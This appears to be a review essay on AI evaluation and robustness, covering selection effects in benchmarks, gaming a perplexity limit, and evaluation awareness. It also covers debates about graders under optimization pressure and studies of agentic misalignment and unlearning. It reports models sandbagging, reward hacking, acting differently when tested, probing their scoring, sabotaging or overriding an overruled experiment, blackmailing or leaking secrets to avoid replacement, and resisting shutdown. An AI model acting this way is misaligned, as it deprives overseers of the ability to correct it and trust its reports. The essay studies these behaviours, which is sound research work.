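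The team started with embarrassing model mistakes that people had posted on social media and sorted them by basic skill. For each skill, they wrote new "seed" questions and tried each question four times on each of five models. They kept a seed only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and reviewers agreed that it was simple, relatable, and surprising for a leading model to miss. The finished exam has 136 families of four closely related questions, each family built from one seed.

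The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which requires a model to be right across repeated tries and across a whole family of questions, meaning a seed and its reworded variants. Much of the difference is arithmetic, because four answers that are each right 96% to 98% of the time, with independent errors, are all right only 85% to 92% of the time. The lower score therefore isn't evidence that the variants are much harder than the seeds. The stricter score still matters because people who automate a task need every step to succeed.

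The results also don't measure failure rates in ordinary use, because the team picked seeds that had caused failures. The selection wasn't very strict, however. If each of the five models got a question wrong just 1% of the time, there would be about an 18% chance of at least one error in 20 tries, which would be enough for the question to pass that filter. The same models would then answer it correctly on nearly every later attempt. Such chance errors, together with improvements in newer models, may explain why the best scores are so high on questions that models had missed.

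The exam was also aimed at five models: two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, all available by early summer 2026. Other models that share the weaknesses of these five face a harder test, as they would with a fixed library of old attacks, so comparisons between companies need some care.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google keeps 432 of the exam's 544 questions private. This makes it hard for developers to train on those questions, but a developer could still score many versions of a model and publish only the best result. With 136 question families and a true score of 86%, the standard error is about three points if each family is scored pass or fail, so the best of 25 equally good versions would score about six points too high. That is about half the 12-point range across the five leading models, which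 score from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Google has also offered prizes for everyday questions that current models still miss, and expects to use winning entries in later versions of the exam. This should keep the exam difficult for the newest models. But scores from successive versions won't be directly comparable, because the questions will change along with the models.

### Can training get around a limit on perplexity?

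Training raises whatever it rewards, so it is awkward to base a rule on one number from the training process. OpenAI and Anthropic debated such a rule in late 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use *perplexity* to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Companies would adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

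Language models first go through *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better text prediction, and a model that predicts text better usually has more ability to build on. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool. He publishes Anthropic's loss figures in the same reply, but argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

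Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. Capability here is the score on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
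| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. These figures can't be compared with Anthropic's, because loss depends on the text and units each company uses. But three of Anthropic's models also had nearly equal losses, with scores of 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

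Kaplan's second objection is that a company could game the limit on loss. The limit reverses the usual incentive, because the company benefits if its model looks worse than it is. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan argues that changes to training could worsen the loss without weakening the model, so a company could evade the limit while giving up almost nothing.

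*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately crude example in which a company builds an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite if Z appears in the test text. Perplexity also rises in a milder version, where one token makes up a thousandth of the text and the model treats it as 10¹⁰⁰ times less likely than it should. Each occurrence adds ln(10¹⁰⁰), or about 230, to the total loss, so the average loss rises by 0.23 and perplexity by 26%, while the model's other predictions hardly change.

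Auditors would easily spot a missing letter. Larsen and colleagues expect them to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability. But they worry that some cases would be unclear, because a company might have good reasons to train on a different objective or tokenize text differently, and either change could affect perplexity. Kaplan's claim that evasion is nearly free therefore seems right if the company reports its own perplexity, but less certain if outsiders can inspect how it trained the model.

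The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan considers this riskier because Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A rule meant to reduce risk could therefore shift effort to the stage of training where models learn to exploit faulty rewards.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on how low a model's perplexity can go. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that carried over to the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. But the estimate comes from a period when nobody had a reason to avoid lowering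 perplexity, and Ivanov doubts it would hold once a limit made later training and longer reasoning the only ways to improve.

Larsen and colleagues nonetheless support the proposal. They think companies could amend a flawed standard as problems appear, and that egregious gaming would probably be discovered. Kaplan would rather track several things besides loss, including capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies. A broader set of measures is harder to evade together, but each is still a proxy. For example, a company could train a model to do badly on the capability tests, and only an auditor who tried to draw out its full ability would discover this.

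### When the model can tell it is being tested

If a model behaves differently during tests, it doesn't help for a developer to stop choosing versions by their scores or for regulators to send auditors. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluation awareness, describes errors in both directions. A model may behave well because it believes someone is testing it, or it may behave badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences, in which case the test exaggerates the danger.

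Suppose a model recognizes a share a of the tests it takes. It misbehaves at rate r₁ when it recognizes a test and at rate r₀ when it doesn't. The evaluator then measures

m = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀.

If r₁ is 1%, r₀ is 10% and the model recognizes 80% of tests, the measured rate is 2.8%. Users, who aren't testing it, would see a rate near 10%. If the next version recognizes 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, its measured rate falls to 1.45%, and the developer could reasonably conclude that safety training has roughly halved the problem.

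This also shows how the three kinds of search can reinforce one another. A developer who keeps the version with the lowest measured misbehavior will favor a high a as readily as a low r₀. Training that rewards good behavior in settings that look like tests has the same bias, and both effects can occur even if the model has no goal of deceiving anyone.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes two ways researchers measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. They can fit a probe to the model's activations and see whether it separates test prompts from prompts that users might send. They can also look at what the model writes or does, for instance whether its reasoning mentions a test. In all six models the paper examined, a linear probe separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

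That is far from perfect detection, and it may still overstate the models' awareness of being tested, because reporting only the best of many layers tends to raise the score. Like the deception probes, these probes may also be detecting other features of the prompts, such as length, format and tidiness, which tend to differ between tests and real use. Remarks in the model's reasoning are more direct evidence, but they miss cases in which the model recognizes a test and doesn't write it down. If training discourages such remarks, they can become less frequent while awareness stays the same.

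Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have reported evaluation awareness in their models. They used different metrics, so their rates are hard to compare or track over time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* predicts that evaluation awareness will persist, because it appears to increase with model size.

In the formula, awareness does no harm if r₁ equals r₀, however common it is, so measuring how awareness affects behavior is more useful than measuring awareness alone. This requires changing how aware the model is and checking whether its behavior changes too. Experimenters can raise awareness by telling the model that it is in a test, or lower it by making the test more realistic or altering the activations that a probe associates with testing. In a 2025 anti-scheming study, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that awareness of being tested reduced covert misbehavior and that unawareness increased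 it. For those models and tasks, r₁ was therefore lower than r₀, and ordinary test results were too favorable.

Such experiments can also mislead. Altering activations may make a model less careful in general, which would increase misbehavior for reasons unrelated to tests. Experimenters can check for this by making equally large changes in random directions and measuring performance on unrelated tasks. Telling a model that it is in a test has a different weakness, since the remark may simply act as a cue to behave well.

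When a model recognizes a test, it is only responding to a difference between settings. This becomes optimization pressure when the model uses that knowledge to choose what will score well, which is easier if it knows how the scoring works. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had made considerable efforts, apparently to learn how they were scored.

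## Does an aligned system need to withstand optimization pressure?

Reward models, refusals and probes can all fail when something searches for their weaknesses. Some researchers expect any sufficiently capable AI to put its own safeguards under this kind of optimization pressure. If they are right, only safeguards that can withstand that pressure are worth much. Others reply that an AI would do this only if its designers had already made a serious mistake, and that avoiding the mistake is easier than building safeguards that survive it.

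Suppose an electricity company uses a model, the planner, to write maintenance schedules for its power lines. A second model, the grader, predicts how many faults each schedule will lead to and gives higher scores to schedules with fewer predicted faults. The grader learned from past fault reports. Lines that nobody inspects produce few reports, so it overrates schedules that put off inspections. Of the schedules an engineer might write, one in 10,000 puts off enough inspections to be dangerous, and the grader scores those schedules above all the others.

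### Why extreme cases matter

If the planner drafts three such schedules and the company uses the one with the highest score, the chance of a dangerous choice is 0.03%. If it drafts 100,000, the chance is over 99.99%. Yudkowsky and Garrabrant argue that capable AI will be closer to the second case. People want capable AI because it finds options they would not have found themselves. But the more widely it searches, the more likely it is to reach cases where an imperfect objective no longer matches the real goal.

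Garrabrant opens *Optimization Amplifies* with a puzzle about the number 82,000, which uses only the digits 0 and 1 in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. When he wrote, nobody knew whether any number above 1 has this property in every base from 2 to 6. A mathematician would call that an open problem, while a scientist would estimate the odds and conclude that clearly no such number exists. Garrabrant thinks the mathematician's mindset is useful for alignment. The company's engineers might say, like the scientist, that a schedule bad enough to black out a city almost never comes up. That is a good reason for confidence if people write the schedules, but a poor one if the planner searches every possible schedule for the highest score.

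Ben Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* considers a worse case, in which the AI itself works against its makers. Pace extends computer scientist Stuart Russell's analogy between safe AI and bridges that stay up. An AI that its makers got slightly wrong might resemble a bridge that looks for its own weak points and hides them until it can bring itself down. Pace quotes Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, to explain how training could produce such a system. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a model that seeks influence will score well because scoring well is a way to get it. High scores therefore can't distinguish this model from one with the intended goals.

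Pace also warns that partial oversight may only move the problem. Guards who watch prisoners in one office block can make them work there, but the prisoners may then dig their tunnel from the next block. Similarly, if the electricity company starts checking for postponed inspections, a planner that optimizes for high scores may keep every inspection on schedule but make each one too short to find anything.

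These arguments are convincing about what a strong search would do to an imperfect grader. They do not establish whether anyone will build a planner that searches so widely, or one that tries to maximize the score at all.

### When the grader supplies the training signal

Developers already run one such search routinely when they train models on other models' scores. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) observes that most plans for aligning a main model rely on *helpers*, other models that train or check it. If the helpers are vulnerable, the main model may exploit them. The essay subjectively rates this risk for several approaches.

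| Use of the helper | Main model's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores answers during training, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Helps people supervise work they can't judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Supports training that copies human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Answers hard questions by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
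| Only audits the main model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

When the helper's score is the training objective, training rewards the main model for exploiting the helper. A model that learns by copying human examples has no comparable reward, and the closest equivalent is memorizing the examples. A model that consults copies of itself has a reason to avoid questions that would make the copies fail, although one bad answer can spread through all the others. An audit gives the main model no direct reward for fooling it, but developers create some pressure to do so if they use the audit to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings.

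The electricity company's riskiest choice is to train the planner on the grader's score. Measurements of overoptimization in reward models support this. Training the planner to copy the engineers' past schedules, and using the grader only as a final check, would be much safer, but the schedules would be hardly better than the ones the engineers already write. The company wants the planner to search for better schedules, and that search also finds schedules that the grader wrongly scores highly.

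FAR.AI is most enthusiastic about alignment methods that would still work with vulnerable helpers, though it admits that this approach needs more development. It doesn't conclude that alignment must wait for robust helpers. It bases this view on a forecast that gives researchers a 20% chance of solving robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of solving it afterward, and a 35% chance of never solving it. The essay counts robustness as solved if nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, which is a fairly low bar.

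### An agent with no wish to fool its grader

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, accepts much of this but concludes that a design is wrong if it needs a grader that is secure against a planner as intelligent as the grader. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train such a grader. His essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard* calls *robust grading* "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Robust grading means scoring plans correctly, even plans optimized to fool the grader.

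Turner compares two schoolchildren. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which makes her rate time spent near the teacher too highly. As the second child gets cleverer, he discovers this and other errors in her judgment. He seeks them out because her rating is all he wants, whereas the first child has no reason to.

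In the same way, a planner that wants high scores will put off inspections as soon as it notices the grader's error. A planner that wants to keep the power on won't, because a mistaken high score doesn't stop a line from failing. If the second planner can reflect on its own reasoning, it will also try to avoid fooling itself, because that would cause more outages. Turner objects to an agent whose goal is the grade, not to using a grader in training.

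Turner adds that good values can be imprecise. One person obsessed with diamonds might prefer pink ones and another white ones, but both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. A planner that cared slightly too much about rural customers would still keep the power on. He concedes that such an agent can make mistakes, and that one of its values may mislead another, much as people talk themselves into things. But he claims that it won't look for such mistakes on purpose.

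The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that Turner compares a flawed grader with successfully instilled values. Suppose the mother tries to raise a child like the first but ends up with one who values challenging work. He enrolls in harder and harder courses, and his grades fall. If the company trains its planner with the flawed grader, the planner may likewise come to value a short list of fault reports instead of working power lines.

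Such a planner would put off inspections without thinking it was fooling anyone. Someone who cares about saving lives might sincerely decide that copying people's minds into a pleasant computer simulation counts as saving them, even if the people who taught them to care would be horrified. An agent that avoids fooling itself protects the values it has, which may not be the ones its designers intended.

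Turner answers that the rewards have to be right only in the situations that occur in training, and only until the agent is capable enough to guard its own values. This requirement is far weaker than correctness on every conceivable plan, but stronger than robustness to natural drift, because training influences which situations occur. Once the planner tries a schedule that the grader overrates, the high score makes similar schedules more common in later training. The grader therefore has to withstand as much search as the training run performs, but not a search by a superintelligence.

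### Is alignment like computer security?

Quintin Pope, who developed this account of values with Turner, disputes the comparison between alignment and computer security. A security filter that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn which attacks work. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time does not become less effective in this way, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, doesn't adapt to defeat the developers' methods.

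Pope also argues that good values can't require perfect robustness, since people don't have it. Extreme pain or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, but we don't consider everyone misaligned for that reason. Pope instead judges people and AIs by whether they steer toward such conditions or away from them. He points out that attempts to jailbreak ChatGPT come from its users, not from ChatGPT itself. Pope agrees that a misaligned AI could become an adversary, but denies that this possibility makes today's training adversarial.

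Pope is right that gradient descent doesn't plan, but overoptimization doesn't require planning. If the company trains its planner on the grader's score, it will get more postponed inspections even though the training program has no such goal. Pope's argument supports the narrower conclusion that this pressure is limited and doesn't devise ways around new defenses.

Anyone relying on the 99% figure must also assume that developers can tolerate or recognize the other 1%. If developers choose among several trained models by safety score, they add optimization pressure, however passive gradient descent may be.

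### Alien concepts or repairable gaps

Turner's position depends on the planner having roughly the right concept of keeping the power on. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* asks whether adversarial examples are evidence that neural networks learn alien concepts, which match ours on ordinary cases and diverge elsewhere, or evidence of gaps that better training can close. In a 2018 exchange with Christiano that the essay quotes, Yudkowsky expected networks to keep "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, and thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Christiano's best guess was that adversarial training would probably work with enough data and a large enough network.

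Some of the evidence the essay reviews favors the alien view, at least for ordinary networks. Ilyas and colleagues altered images to fool one network, then trained a new classifier only on those images and the wrong labels the first network gave them. The new classifier still did well on ordinary photographs, so networks seem to use patterns that predict the right label but that people don't notice. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. It made no errors on 10 million random points, yet a search still found points that it misclassified.

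Other results suggest that the gaps can be repaired. After Madry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against attacks, the changes that fooled it began to make sense to people. For example, a search turned a 9 into a 4 by deleting part of its loop. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo searched for small changes to photographs that would fool attack-trained networks, and found that these changes also altered what people reported seeing when the images appeared for up to 0.8 seconds. The changes measured up to 30 on a scale where two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. Random changes of size 30 had no effect on people.

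*Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes this as a sign that better methods may eventually remove the squiggles. Later results from Salvatore and colleagues only partly fit that view, since even their most robust networks accepted a far wider range of images than real photographs cover.

Extending the result to the planner is harder. Adversarial training needs a list of permitted changes and a correct label for each altered case. With photographs, developers can assume that a picture labeled "dog" keeps that label after a tiny change. No similar rule covers a maintenance schedule, where moving one date may cause a blackout, so somebody would have to label unusual schedules one by one. A comment beneath the essay adds that human judgment may also have adversarial examples, as the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues suggests. If so, a grader that copied human judgment perfectly would copy those errors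 too.

### Avoiding the search altogether

The two camps disagree less than the argument about graders suggests. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, which presents Yudkowsky's side, holds that an advanced AI should never be designed in a way that puts it in conflict with its operators. If operators expect an AI to look for a way onto the internet and rely on it not finding one, they are assuming they have thought of everything it might try. They should instead build an AI that doesn't look, and then disconnect it anyway as a fallback, just as nuclear engineers build a containment shell around a reactor they have designed not to melt down.

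Turner quotes the same principle against agents that aim for high grades. So both sides would advise the electricity company not to build a planner that tries to fool the grader and then rely on the grader not being fooled. A reply from MIRI's side beneath *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* makes this agreement explicit, explaining that Yudkowsky thinks most of the difficulty is in getting to a system that never becomes a powerful adversary, and that getting there requires security-style caution.

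How hard that is remains in dispute. Arbital gives the example of a shutdown button. If designers reward the AI for having a button, it will want nobody to press it. If they reward it for shutting down whenever people want it to, it will want people not to want it shut down. The problem arises because a general search for ways to reach a goal includes ways to avoid being switched off. Even a planner that sincerely wants to prevent power outages might resist a shutdown that it expected to cause one. Good values in Turner's sense may therefore not be enough to keep an AI from working against its safeguards. Arbital calls putting the principle into practice a major open problem, while Turner and Pope expect ordinary training to get much further.

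### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether anything in the system is rewarded for defeating the property. This depends on how the grader's score is used. If the score trains the planner or picks the schedule, the search favors schedules that the grader overrates, regardless of the planner's goals. If the grader only checks finished schedules and its verdicts never affect training, most of that pressure disappears. But training could still have produced a planner with hidden goals, which would give it its own reasons to pass the check. Pace takes this possibility more seriously than Pope does.

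The strength of a search is hard to judge from the number of plans compared. Turner notes that people usually compare a few plans, not every possible one, so their errors stay modest. Shah replies that a short list is no safer in itself, because it matters how those plans were produced. Three schedules from a planner trained for millions of rounds on the grader's score may reflect far more search than 100,000 schedules that engineers wrote.

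One response is to improve the grader as the planner improves, since judging a plan should be easier than inventing one. Turner doubts this holds when the planner knows how the grader works and tailors its plans to deceive it. The experiments with KataGo offer some support for both views, since new opponents kept winning but some defenses increased the resources needed for an attack.

The two sides also differ on whether people can recover from a failure. Christiano calls a setting *low-stakes* if no small group of decisions matters much. Developers can then keep training the model on new cases as they arise, and only its average behavior over a long period is important. If a bad schedule cuts off one street for an hour, the company can tolerate a failure rate of one in 10,000. In a *high-stakes* setting, a few decisions can do irreversible harm. To keep the chance of any disaster below 1%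 over a million such decisions, the failure rate has to be below about one in 100 million. Confirming this with random tests would take about 300 million cases without a failure.

That calculation involves no search, so high stakes are a separate reason to demand more than good average behavior. They explain an intermediate position in the comments on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, where one commenter argues that developers need very low failure rates but needn't assume that anything is working against them. The exception is a failure that creates an adversary, such as when a detector happens to miss a model with hostile goals. The model may then actively prevent anyone from correcting the error.

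Even when stakes are low, the grader remains under optimization pressure, because continued training on its scores keeps searching for behavior that scores well. Christiano therefore treats finding a good enough reward as the main remaining problem in such settings. People also have to notice failures in time to correct them. At the electricity company, postponing inspections would at first make the fault reports look better, and the lines might deteriorate for years before anyone saw a reason to retrain the planner. A series of minor decisions could then add up to a high-stakes failure.

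Finally, outsiders may be able to search too. Suppose the planner reads reports from contractors, and one contractor wants to skip an expensive inspection. The contractor can reword a report until the planner agrees to a delay. The planner's good values don't prevent this, since it may believe the line is sound. Pope expects an AI that knows it can be fooled to take precautions, and this one could compare the report with other records. But wanting to avoid deception doesn't guarantee success, and each contractor may have many chances to fool the planner.

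FAR.AI worries less about this than about vulnerable helpers, because an aligned AI that others can fool isn't necessarily dangerous and might learn to repair its own weaknesses. But if even superintelligent systems never become robust, FAR.AI suggests they might keep exploiting one another, deter one another with threats, or agree to modify themselves so that they can't attack. The electricity company could more simply limit who can send the planner anything to read.

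## Which published claims rest on the weaker kind of evidence?

Readers need to know when a paper has evidence of robustness to optimization pressure, whether or not they think alignment requires it. But authors use "robust" both for a good score on a new benchmark and for surviving a long attack. Five questions help to tell the two apart.

1. What did the testers vary? A model that copes with new wordings may still fail after a change to its weights.
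2. Did anyone choose the cases after seeing how this system responded? If not, the test was static.
3. What was the chooser trying to achieve? Fine-tuning data picked to teach arithmetic puts little pressure on refusals, while data picked to remove refusals puts a lot.
4. How large was the search budget, and had failures leveled off when it ran out? If they were still rising, a slightly longer search would probably have found more.
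5. Did the testers repeat the search on the final system? Several defended versions of KataGo looked safe until someone trained a new opponent against them.

Reporting robustness to drift is legitimate if the paper calls it that. Words such as "adversarial" or "complete" mislead readers when they imply more than the authors tested.

### Better scores on unfamiliar benchmarks

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, report that their training method, ShaPO, "consistently improves safety robustness". ShaPO trains a model on pairs of safer and less safe answers. It first uses a probe to pick out the 1% of neurons that seem most relevant to safety. During training, it looks for a small change to those neurons that would do the most damage, and teaches the model to prefer the safer answer despite that change:

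L(θ) = max L_align(θ + ε), with the maximum over all ε no larger than ρ.

Here θ is the model's weights, L_align is the ordinary training loss, and ε is a change confined to the selected neurons. The training therefore includes a search, but a very short one, because it approximates the maximum with a single gradient step.

Yang and colleagues trained models on one safety dataset and tested them on four others. They did not adapt the test prompts to the models or search for prompts that would produce unsafe answers. On Llama 3 8B, the average rate of unsafe answers was 46.3% before safety training and 0.7% with the better of two versions of ShaPO. Most of that improvement came from Dr.DPO, the existing method that this version builds on, which reached 2.1% by itself. Adding ShaPO to a plainer method lowered the rate only from 22.9% to 20.2%. Some of the differences also rest on very few answers.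 HarmBench results move in steps of half a percentage point, which implies 200 prompts, so the gap there between Dr.DPO's 2.0% and ShaPO's 0.5% is three answers.

In another test, they flipped up to 40% of the preference labels in the training data, and ShaPO again did best. This is also natural drift, because they set the share of labels to flip but didn't search for the most damaging ones.

Yang and colleagues describe these results as robustness to domain shift and noisy labels, which is what they tested. They go further when they argue that ShaPO implies "stronger safety guarantees" against changes to the weights. Their argument uses an approximate formula for how far the weights can move before the model becomes unsafe:

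δ ≈ √(2(τ − L)/λ),

where L is the current loss, τ is the loss at which the model counts as unsafe, and λ is the sharpest curvature of the loss. ShaPO lowered λ from 9.5 to 6.2 compared with Dr.DPO, which would increase the safe distance by about 23% if L stayed the same. But they measured λ only for the selected neurons, so the calculation leaves out changes to the rest of the model. They also didn't fine-tune the finished models or search for a harmful change to the weights, either of which would have tested the prediction.

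### A proof about the worst case

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, do prove something about optimization pressure. They study *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Their model is a simplified, one-layer version of a language model that learns to fit straight-line relationships. Its error under "adversarial" shifts is at most

ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a remainder of order 1/N.

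Here d is the number of input variables, m is a measure of the model's capacity, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and ρ is how far the tasks may shift, measured as a Wasserstein distance. This distance depends on how much probability moves and how far it moves. A limit on it allows cases that had probability zero before the shift, which a limit on the density ratio does not. The bound covers every shift up to size ρ, so no search within that limit can push the error above the bound, whatever its budget.

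Zhang and colleagues conclude that the largest safe shift grows at least as fast as √m, so quadrupling a model's capacity would at least double it. The bound supports this only for small shifts, because the term with ρ² doesn't shrink as m grows. With their value of ½ for C₂, 16 examples, and a tolerated error increase of 0.1, the bound can't certify a shift larger than about 0.9, however large the model is.

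To see whether the pattern extends to real language models, they gave 21 models example questions with two possible answers and flipped some of the example labels. They recorded the largest share of flipped labels with which a model could still answer more than 70% of new questions correctly. With eight examples, this share rose from 44% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 59% for one with 3 billion. But with four examples, a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did slightly worse than the 3-billion-parameter model.

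This experiment is much weaker evidence than the proof, partly because nobody chose the flips for their effect on a particular model. When more than half the labels are wrong, a model that still answers correctly must also be relying on something other than the examples, so its score is a poor measure of how robustly it learns from them. Models that did well with correct labels also tolerated more flips (correlation 0.90), so much of the apparent robustness may be ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues had to correct for the same problem when they compared image classifiers.

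Zhang and colleagues call the experiment "a qualitative stress test" and say tests with real adversarial prompts are still needed. The paper's title is much broader than that description. General ability also poorly predicted resistance to attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's contest data.

### Training character and values

In several recent papers, researchers try to give models a stable character, hoping it will guide them in situations they weren't trained for. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to adopt 11 personas, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. They report that this training gives "increased robustness to adversarial attacks" compared with describing the persona in a prompt or adjusting the model's activations.

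The attacks were eight fixed instructions to drop any role-play, which the researchers added to 500 ordinary prompts. A classifier then judged which persona each answer matched. In a second test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model had to respond to "Tell me more". The classifier's score (1 is perfect) was 0.86 to 0.95 after the full training and 0.66 to 0.84 after only the first stage.

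These results support the comparison between methods, but both tests were static, so nobody rewrote an instruction after a model had resisted it. The tests also measure whether a character persists, not whether it is good. One of the 11 personas was deliberately malicious, and a model with that persona would get a high score for staying malicious. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that relying on classifiers may bias the results and that all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

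Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, make a claim that is explicitly about drift. To improve how safety training carries over to new settings, they train a model on documents that discuss its *model spec*, a written description of how its developers want it to behave, before training it on example conversations. In a small demonstration, two models learned the same preferences about cheese. One had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them as pro-American values. Each model's preferences on unrelated subjects then followed the explanation it had been trained on.

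Li and colleagues also tested the method on *agentic misalignment*, in which a model acting through tools does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. In their evaluation, a model that handles a company's email learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this, for example by leaking secrets. The method cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training only on conversations that included the model's reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. With enough data, that simpler training also brought the second model's rate close to zero, and when both methods score that low, the test can't show which would last longer under search. Li and colleagues conclude that harder evaluations are needed.

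### From zero failures to new ones

Anthropic has used related methods on models it has released. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company reduced agentic misalignment after Claude 4. It first trained on examples of good behavior in thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the evaluation, which lowered the rate of misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4 only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the model also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%.

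Training on a much smaller dataset that looked nothing like the evaluation then produced an equally low rate. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The resulting model also did best overall on a broader automated assessment. Training on scenarios that resembled the evaluation worked less well outside those scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the evaluation, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received it. Training on scenarios close to the evaluation had made the evaluation score less informative, as Campbell's law predicts.

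The advice data are fairly good evidence of robustness to drift. They involve some optimization pressure, because the team compared many datasets by their scores on the same few evaluations. The broader assessment helps check for this, since a dataset that scored best only by luck would be less likely to do well there too.

Kutasov and colleagues also report that the improvement "persisted" through reinforcement learning, but they chose training tasks that target harmlessness, so the later training pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. This is an easier test than training on unrelated tasks, and far easier than training that rewards misbehavior. They state that they don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating. They also call Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the agentic misalignment evaluations "not a guarantee of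 safety across all possible situations".

A deliberate search for failures soon justified that caution. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, wrote new scenarios, had an auditing program play them out with leading models, read the transcripts, and revised the scenarios to bring out failures. In one scenario, an AI agent at a research lab objects to an experiment, and the project lead overrules it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs.

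Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, but it always told the team. Two newer Claude models did the same in 2 and 5 of 20 runs. Openly overriding a manager is much less serious than blackmail, and the earlier score of 0% may well still be accurate for the scenarios it covered, but a search found others in which the model acted against its instructions.

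The lower rates in the newer models are weak evidence of progress. Lynch and colleagues developed this scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then ran it unchanged on the other models, so for those models it was closer to a fixed library of old attacks than to a new search. The researchers warn that a low rate may mean only that they didn't find a version that would have worked on that model. The sample is also small enough that a model that never secretly sabotaged the experiment in 20 runs could still do so up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence.

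### Making unlearning last

*Unlearning* is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. It matters most for models with published weights, because further training may bring the knowledge back. Claims that unlearning lasts therefore need especially close attention to the purpose of that further training.

*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to unlearning that is meant to make the result less sensitive to later fine-tuning. The penalty uses a single dataset, which can be unrelated to the removed knowledge. Across six later fine-tuning tasks, including math and judging the sentiment of a text, the method was on average 23% more robust than a leading alternative. These tasks were "unanticipated" because the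 penalty did not use them, but they were meant to teach something else, so the result is about natural drift in the weights. It is still useful, because drift alone can undo unlearning. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of what a model had supposedly forgotten.

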